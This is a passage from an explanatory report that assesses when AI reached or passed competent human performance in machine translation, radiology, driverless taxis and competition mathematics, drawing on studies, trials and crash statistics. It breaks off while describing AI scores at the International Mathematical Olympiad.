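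Automatic scores are a poor substitute for such raters. In 2025 Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it between eighth and 12th for English-to-Japanese translation. Its developers had trained it to do well on similar automatic scores. Many scoring programs also compare a translation with a human reference, and can penalise a correct translation where the reference is wrong. Kim and colleagues found errors in between 19% and 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. When they replaced names in references with wrong ones, none of the scoring programs they tested reliably detected the errors, which changed which system scored higher in up to eight of the 36 possible pairings of nine systems.

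### People as editors

For its 2026 comparison, WMT provided no human reference for many language pairs and encouraged translators to edit machine output for the rest. For a related contest in scoring translations, the organisers also supplied "pseudo-references", machine translations chosen automatically. *In the Blind* (2026) describes how they were selected. About 99% of them came unedited from AI models, and people had edited the rest. Machine output has thus begun to replace human translation as the standard for judging machine translation.

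These changes make it harder to measure how far AI is ahead of unaided translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranks the entries for 21 language pairs, only seven of which include a translation that a person wrote from scratch. Those translations ranked 13.3 on average, around the middle of the field. Machine drafts edited by people ranked 1.3 on average in the six pairs where they appeared, ahead of every fully automatic system.

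An AI model produced this ranking, so it deserves less trust than WMT's human evaluations. The model ranked the unaided human translation eighth in Icelandic and ninth in Estonian, although human raters had ranked human translations first in both languages a year earlier. It may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output often does. If human raters confirm the result, translation in 2026 resembles chess in 2005, when a person working with a program could still beat the program alone.

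## Radiology and medical imaging

Between 2016 and 2023, AI matched medical specialists at a few narrow tasks, such as spotting one eye disease in photographs or breast cancer in X-rays. Developers also claimed parity at other tasks, but many of their programs did worse in ordinary hospitals than in tests. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, are still in short supply. AI's best results so far come from breast screening, where radiologists who use it have found more cancers than radiologists working in pairs.

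### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. Hinton argued that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five years because it would get far more experience than any of them. In a longer version of the quote, on the teaching site MRI Questions, he added that it might take ten.

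Gans separates the forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic reading of images from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depends on what other work they do. Hinton later made a similar distinction, saying in 2025 that his remark was only about image analysis and was wrong on timing but not on direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton put the error at about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031.

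### CheXNet

In November 2017, a Stanford team seemed to prove Hinton right. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that their neural network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. They trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and tested it on 420 images that four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, also labelled.

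The team used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a reader's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of real cases the reader catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reader who is right in half of their positive calls and catches a third of the cases has an F1 score of 0.4. CheXNet scored 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, so CheXNet beat their average of 0.387 but was slightly behind the best of them. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that CheXNet is more accurate than "a panel of board-certified radiologists", but the four worked separately, and nobody tested CheXNet against their combined opinion.

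The scores also measure agreement more than accuracy. Nobody had established which patients really had pneumonia, so the team compared each reader with each of the others in turn, treated the other reader's labels as the truth, and averaged the results. Each radiologist was compared with three colleagues and CheXNet itself. This method rewards typical judgements, so a reader who is right when everyone else is wrong loses points. An F1 score of 0.387 between two readers means that they agreed on only about a quarter of the X-rays that either called pneumonia. With so much disagreement among the experts, a program could score above their average without being good at diagnosing pneumonia.

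Critics focused on the labels in ChestX-ray14, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Such software can misread a phrase like "no sign of pneumonia". A radiologist later checked about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and another collection. ChestX-ray14 labels indicating a disease were usually 10% to 30% less likely to be right than the collection's documentation stated. These errors weaken the paper's claim of record scores on all 14 diseases in the collection, because those scores relied on the extracted labels. They do not explain CheXNet's lead over the four radiologists, because the radiologists had labelled the images for that test themselves.

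The Stanford group gave its next program a better test, comparing it with nine radiologists and treating the majority vote of three chest specialists as the correct answer. The program reached the radiologists' level on 11 of 14 findings and did worse on the other three.

### Accuracy at new hospitals

CheXNet's test images came from the same source as its training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained similar programs and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a program scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

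| Source of training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The program with both sources had the best score and the largest drop, which the researchers traced to the hospitals' different pneumonia rates. At Mount Sinai 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861. Neural networks can easily learn such a rule. One that the team trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time.

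The same program scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was about as good as its performance within either hospital. The original score of 0.931 had overstated how good the program was, and it did not get worse at finding pneumonia when it moved to Indiana. The programs trained at a single hospital did get worse at the other large hospital. Their scores fell less in Indiana, and those drops could be chance because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

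Such drops are common. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Among the 2024 programs whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

### Computer-aided mammography

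Test results and clinical results differed even before deep learning. In 1998, after promising tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. Starting in 2001, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used the software. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of US mammograms.

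The study that did most to damage the software's reputation, described by Mousa, covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software during that time, biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Only 156 women in the data had cancer after their clinic adopted the software, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised by NEJM Clinician, also found more recalls for further tests and no change in the share of cancers that radiologists caught. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

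Radiologists trusted the software's marks too much, which was part of the problem. In a 2004 experiment cited by Mousa, breast-screening specialists who saw the marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without them found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, probably because readers assumed that unmarked films showed no cancer.

Better software has not removed this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested readers on brain scans. False alarms from the AI cut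 the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63% to 23%, but did not affect very experienced readers. That comparison had only 30 readings per group. Researchers also choose how many wrong suggestions to include in such experiments, so the results show how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

### Retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness. By late 2016 a Google program had matched eight ophthalmologists at diagnosing it from photographs. When Google tried the program in Thai clinics two years later, the program rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to take them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections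 delayed results for others.

In 2018 the FDA allowed IDx-DR, a program for the same disease, to give a result without a doctor reading the image. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The ophthalmologists whose average AI Impacts used as expert level caught a slightly smaller share of diseased eyes and cleared a slightly larger share of healthy ones. The comparison is rough because the patients and answer keys were different, but it puts IDx-DR at about the level of an average specialist.

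The clearance covers only adults who have never had a retinopathy diagnosis. The clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the program must withhold a result if glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them. This makes the program safer but, as in Thailand, leaves some patients without a result.

### Obstacles besides accuracy

Even an accurate program may not help with most of a radiologist's work. Mousa explains that most programs look for one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a small part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the programs but only a minority of US scans.

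Approval is harder to get for a program that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool has to show only that it performs as well as tools already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any scan it cannot handle. A retrained program needs approval again, so hospitals tend to use older versions.

Malpractice insurance is another barrier. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and many policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. Insurers fear that a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone notices.

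Some of this caution is about accuracy. Regulators and insurers are asking whether a program will stay accurate on patients unlike those in its tests, and the evidence from new hospitals gives them good reason to ask. When developers can show that it will, the other barriers are easier to remove. For example, the maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the program's mistakes if the clinics follow the conditions of its approval.

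Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent most of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking which scans doctors had ordered. The 36% figure is old and may be too low for the profession as a whole. One commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans.

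### Radiologists' jobs and pay

According to Mousa, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places for radiologists in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty, with average pay of $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015. Demand has remained strong since Mousa gathered these figures. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) cites a television report from October 2026 which said that radiologists were in more demand than ever. Knowable Magazine reports a projection that their number will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

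Hospitals have had many AI programs to choose from. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology.

These employment figures are weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, because the number of scans can grow as reading gets faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more with CT scans. Doctors responded to faster results by ordering more scans, and the number per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. AI could therefore take over a good deal of reading while demand for radiologists kept rising, at least for some years.

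### The MASAI trial

Breast screening, where the older software had failed, has since produced the best evidence in favour of AI. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial MASAI, 105,934 women were assigned at random to this standard method or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI group's screening worked:

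1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists had instructions to look at the image without the marks first.
4. The radiologists were to recall women whose risk was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

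The radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). They found 29% more cancers in the AI group with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

The table compares MASAI with the older US software and with three later programmes. The Danish and German figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the Korean figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

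| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 without software | With software | Women recalled for further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US clinics, 1998–2002 | 4.15 | 4.20 | Up from 10.1% to 13.2% |
| Sweden, MASAI | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.9% without AI, 2.1% with it |
| Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8% without AI, 3.7% with it |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | Down by about a fifth |
| South Korea | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change |

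Only the Swedish trial assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the results elsewhere. But all four recent programmes found more cancers without a significant increase in recalls, which the older software never achieved.

### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers helps patients only if the extra ones would have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

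*MASAI RCT*, published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (P = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists in the AI group had found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have caused harm. Earlier detection is the more likely explanation, because many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the trial found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early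 cancer. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so we don't know whether the extra diagnoses saved lives.

For the same reason, the trial's sensitivity figures should be compared with caution. Screening caught 80.5% of the 420 cancers in the AI group and 73.8% of the 355 in the other group, but the AI group's total was larger because it included cancers that might have gone undiagnosed in the other group during those two years.

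### AI without a radiologist

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so its results reflect radiologists and AI working together. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD compared AI alone with two radiologists on the same women. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (margin of error 0.93 to 1.04), while AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. Two radiologists are a fairly high standard. In a large Danish screening population, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and two readers together caught 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*.

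Laboratory comparisons make AI look stronger than this. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a program that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on sets of test cases. In studies of this kind, AI had an average AUC of 0.87 on ordinary mammograms and radiologists had 0.81. But when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during real screening, the two did about equally well. Radiologists may read differently in a laboratory. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had almost no relation to their accuracy with real patients. Parity claims that rely on test sets could therefore be misleading even if the AI's score carries over to the clinic.

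One proposal is to let AI clear the easiest cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The study is weaker evidence than MASAI because the AI did not affect any patient's care.

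Blackstone, a surgeon, thinks such caution has gone too far. Radiologists miss something important in 3% to 4% of scans, a rate that has hardly changed since 1949, and Blackstone argues that using AI for paperwork while people read all the scans does nothing to reduce those errors. This argument is strong for mammograms but much weaker for other scans, which have had no trial like MASAI.

### Prostate scans

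A study from October 2026 tested AI on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the prostate, a harder kind of image. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that researchers trained a program on 18,471 scans and tested it on three groups of patients from outside the training set. Its AUC for finding significant cancers was between 0.84 and 0.89. The researchers concluded that it performed about as well as standard radiology readings, and did not say it was better.

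The program's results still varied from place to place. With the same cut-off for a positive result, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in one screening group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another, it found a similar number of cancers and led to 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital would not know in advance which result to expect, so the researchers recommend testing the program locally and continuing to monitor it.

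### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models could remove the need for a separate program for each finding, since one model can accept any image and describe what it shows. Their medical reasoning is already strong. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing patients from written case descriptions scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

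Images have been harder for AI. Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases from September 2025, compared general-purpose models with people. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do. The test also required only a single diagnosis from selected images, whereas a radiologist reading an ordinary chest scan has to check every organ in hundreds of images, notice findings nobody asked about, and decide which matter.

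### What has reached parity, and when

AI has reached competent-human level on single findings in several areas. It reached that level for retinopathy in 2016, on good photographs, and by 2018 a program could do the task in clinics without a doctor. In breast screening, AI alone matched pairs of radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023. AI reached this level for prostate cancer in 2026, though its performance varied between groups. CheXNet's 2017 result shows only that a program agreed with radiologists about pneumonia slightly more than they agreed with each other.

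AI is not clearly superhuman at any of these tasks. Ten years after a program matched eight ophthalmologists, there is still no good evidence that AI is much better than the best ophthalmologists. This may be partly because programs are graded against the consensus of experts, whom they therefore cannot outscore. Breast screening avoids that limit because biopsies and later diagnoses show who had cancer. A clear lead is most likely to appear there, but so far the results that beat two radiologists have come from radiologists working with AI, not from AI alone.

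There is no date yet for parity in reading whole scans. Each approved program covers a small part of the task, and the general-purpose models that might cover all of it were well behind radiologists when Radiology's Last Exam tested them in 2025.

AI is even further from doing a radiologist's whole job. If all its radiologists vanished, which is Cotra's test, a hospital would lose nearly all its scan reports, whereas losing its AI would mostly just slow its work. Hinton forecast that AI would do better than radiologists within ten years at most. That period ended in 2026 without the forecast coming true even for single findings, on which AI and radiologists are roughly level.

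## Driving

By 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, were crashing much less often than the average human driver in the same cities. Developers took 16 years to go from the first big race for driverless vehicles to the first public taxi rides without a driver, and about three more to show that the taxis were safer than average drivers. Driving has no champion to beat and no answer key, and good drivers differ from others mostly in having fewer crashes, which are rare events. The only convincing way to compare AI with people is therefore to count crashes over millions of miles on public roads.

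### From desert races to taxi rides

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. None finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's won. The base had no pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary drivers, so finishing the course did not show that a vehicle could drive as well as a competent person.

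Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Early forecasts were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using self-driving cars within five years, and in 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that date. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, but only in Phoenix. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

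The service has since grown quickly, reaching 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

### How many miles a comparison needs

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Suppose a driverless fleet has covered some distance without a death. If its true death rate were the same as the human one, the chance of such a clean record would be

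chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, the chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 37%, so a clean record over that distance proves little. The chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because showing with 95% confidence that an event is no more common than a given rate takes about three times the average distance between events at that rate, with no events. At 850,000 miles per person, 300 million miles is about 350 lifetimes of driving.

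A single death, even one caused by another driver, raises the required distance to about 470 million miles. A fleet with only 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive about 7 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of proving that it was safer.

Comparing rates of less serious crashes gives an answer in fewer miles because those crashes are more common. Waymo made this point in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), adding that a large difference between two crash rates takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's figures for human crash rates on the streets where it operates, and to the national death rate, which comes from another source.

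| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

### Waymo's crash record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

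Waymo has continued to publish results using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over that distance. Its count includes every injury crash in which another road user or object touched a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid parking space.

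| Type of injury crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles travelling side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind now make up nearly half of the company's injury crashes. This type fell least, probably because a careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over the car behind.

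Waymo counted three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is narrower, from about 79% to 85%. Both ranges account only for chance and assume that the human figures are exactly right, though those figures are less certain than Waymo's.

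### How to count human crashes

People do not report every crash to the police, while US regulators require companies such as Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of such crashes that the US road safety agency estimates go unreported nationally. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

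The researchers also give each part of a city the same weight in the human rate as it has in Waymo's mileage, because crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods, where taxis get much of their business. This makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, gets 1.27 using police reports from the whole urban area without either adjustment.

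The IIHS study is the best check on Waymo's claims because no Waymo employee took part, although the mileage still came from the company. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected reports of 736 crashes that vehicles from Waymo and other companies had on public roads while driving themselves between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and counted only the 22% for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe". This makes human and driverless crashes roughly comparable without estimating how many crashes people don't report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement and the companies' descriptions.

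Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less common (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

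The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's own analysis finds the largest reduction in injury crashes among those three cities in San Francisco. The two analyses use different human crash rates, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is about half of even the lower human rate, which comes from IIHS. Waymo is therefore ahead of human drivers by either method, though the size of its lead varies.

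It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo, but average drivers covering 50 million miles on the same roads would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to compare them.

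### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, since insurers record claims against human drivers and against Waymo in similar ways. They are also a better guide to fault, because people claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two claims studies. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same postal areas, and no injury claims. The study is not fully independent, because three of its six authors also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers.

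The second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared only with drivers of recent models, which have modern safety features, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer, so better brakes and warning systems cannot explain most of its lead.

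### Empty cars

A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk of injury, and 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved empty cars. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car. It adds that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys, a measure that doesn't depend on whether its own car is occupied, have also fallen by 82%. This is a good answer to the objection that empty cars explain the result.

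Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a taxi drives twice as far as a private car to complete the same trip, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip, which is still large.

### Average drivers and careful ones

The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls beating these figures "better than nothing" but too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how people drive on average from how well a person could drive, and consider both fair comparisons.

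Nobody can yet use real crash rates to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles those people drive. To match Waymo's figures, they would have to get into injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver, which some careful people may do.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with the company's software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is limited evidence of skill, because any driver who doesn't speed or run red lights avoids causing many fatal crashes. The second is better evidence, but it depends on how realistically the simulation models the other cars.

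### Weather, roads and remote help

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and includes almost no driving in snow. Waymo's service in Denver, which has snowy winters, opened to the public only in September 2026, after the published data ended. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. They could not calculate crash rates by speed limit, so some of Waymo's lead in their study may come from driving on slower streets.

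Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The mapped area is growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion within a week in October. But Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, only about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

The cars can also ask a person at a remote centre for help in confusing situations. Waymo says that these staff supply information and that the car remains responsible for the driving. The staff probably explain little of the fall in crashes, because they could hardly prevent a collision that develops in a second or two. However, the safety record is that of a system that includes people. If those people were taken away, as in Cotra's test, the cars might still be safe, but some would presumably get stuck.

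### Cruise and other failures

Waymo's record does not show that other companies' driverless cars are as safe. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its driverless service that month. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

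One crash is weak evidence about a fleet's overall safety, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. The comparison included only about 750,000 driverless miles from Cruise, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites the recall as one of several incidents. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Because a faulty software update can affect every car in a fleet at once, while a bad driver affects only one car, a good average safety record is a less reliable guide to future safety for a fleet than for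 human drivers as a group.

### Dating parity

Within Waymo's service area, AI reached the level of a competent human driver between 2020 and early 2023. Public rides began in 2020, but that shows only that Waymo believed its cars were ready. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) then reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. By the rule of three, that result rules out a rate above three injury crashes per million miles, which is roughly the rate for average drivers. It is therefore reasonable evidence that AI had matched average drivers, but not that it was better.

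AI has driven clearly better than the average driver since late 2023. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 7.14 million driverless miles up to the end of that October and reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks. The IIHS study confirmed the lead in July 2026. AI therefore went from about average to clearly better than average in three years or less, after taking 16 years to get from the first desert race to public service.

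That is not a parity gap as defined for the other fields, because nobody has compared Waymo with the best human drivers. Nor has anyone shown that Waymo has a lower death rate than average drivers, or that it is safer than they are in snow, on freeways or on country roads. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate their crash rates. No car on sale or in service can drive itself everywhere a person can.

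## Mathematics

AI took two years to go from a silver-medal score to a perfect one at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Between May and November 2026, it solved research problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs are the best evidence of clearly superhuman AI performance outside games. The time from human parity to clearly superhuman performance depends on whether one measures mathematical ability by contests, proofs or the choice of good questions.

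### From school problems to the Olympiad

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of problems from American school contests. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40% of a sample, and a three-time IMO gold medallist solved 90%. The best AI models of the time solved about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022 and OpenAI's o1 reached 95% in September 2024. AI therefore took a little over two years to go from passing the student's score to passing the medallist's.

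Progress was faster on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying round for the US national Olympiad. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 12% of the exam's questions in May 2024, and o1 solved 74% four months later.

The IMO is much harder. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs.

| Year | AI developer | AI's score out of 42 | Contestants with 42 |
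|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 (silver) | 1 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 35 (gold) | 5 |
| 2026 | RedNote and Huawei | 42 | 7 |

The 2024 result came from two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which finished one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language for the programs. One solution took three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 the models read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the time limit.

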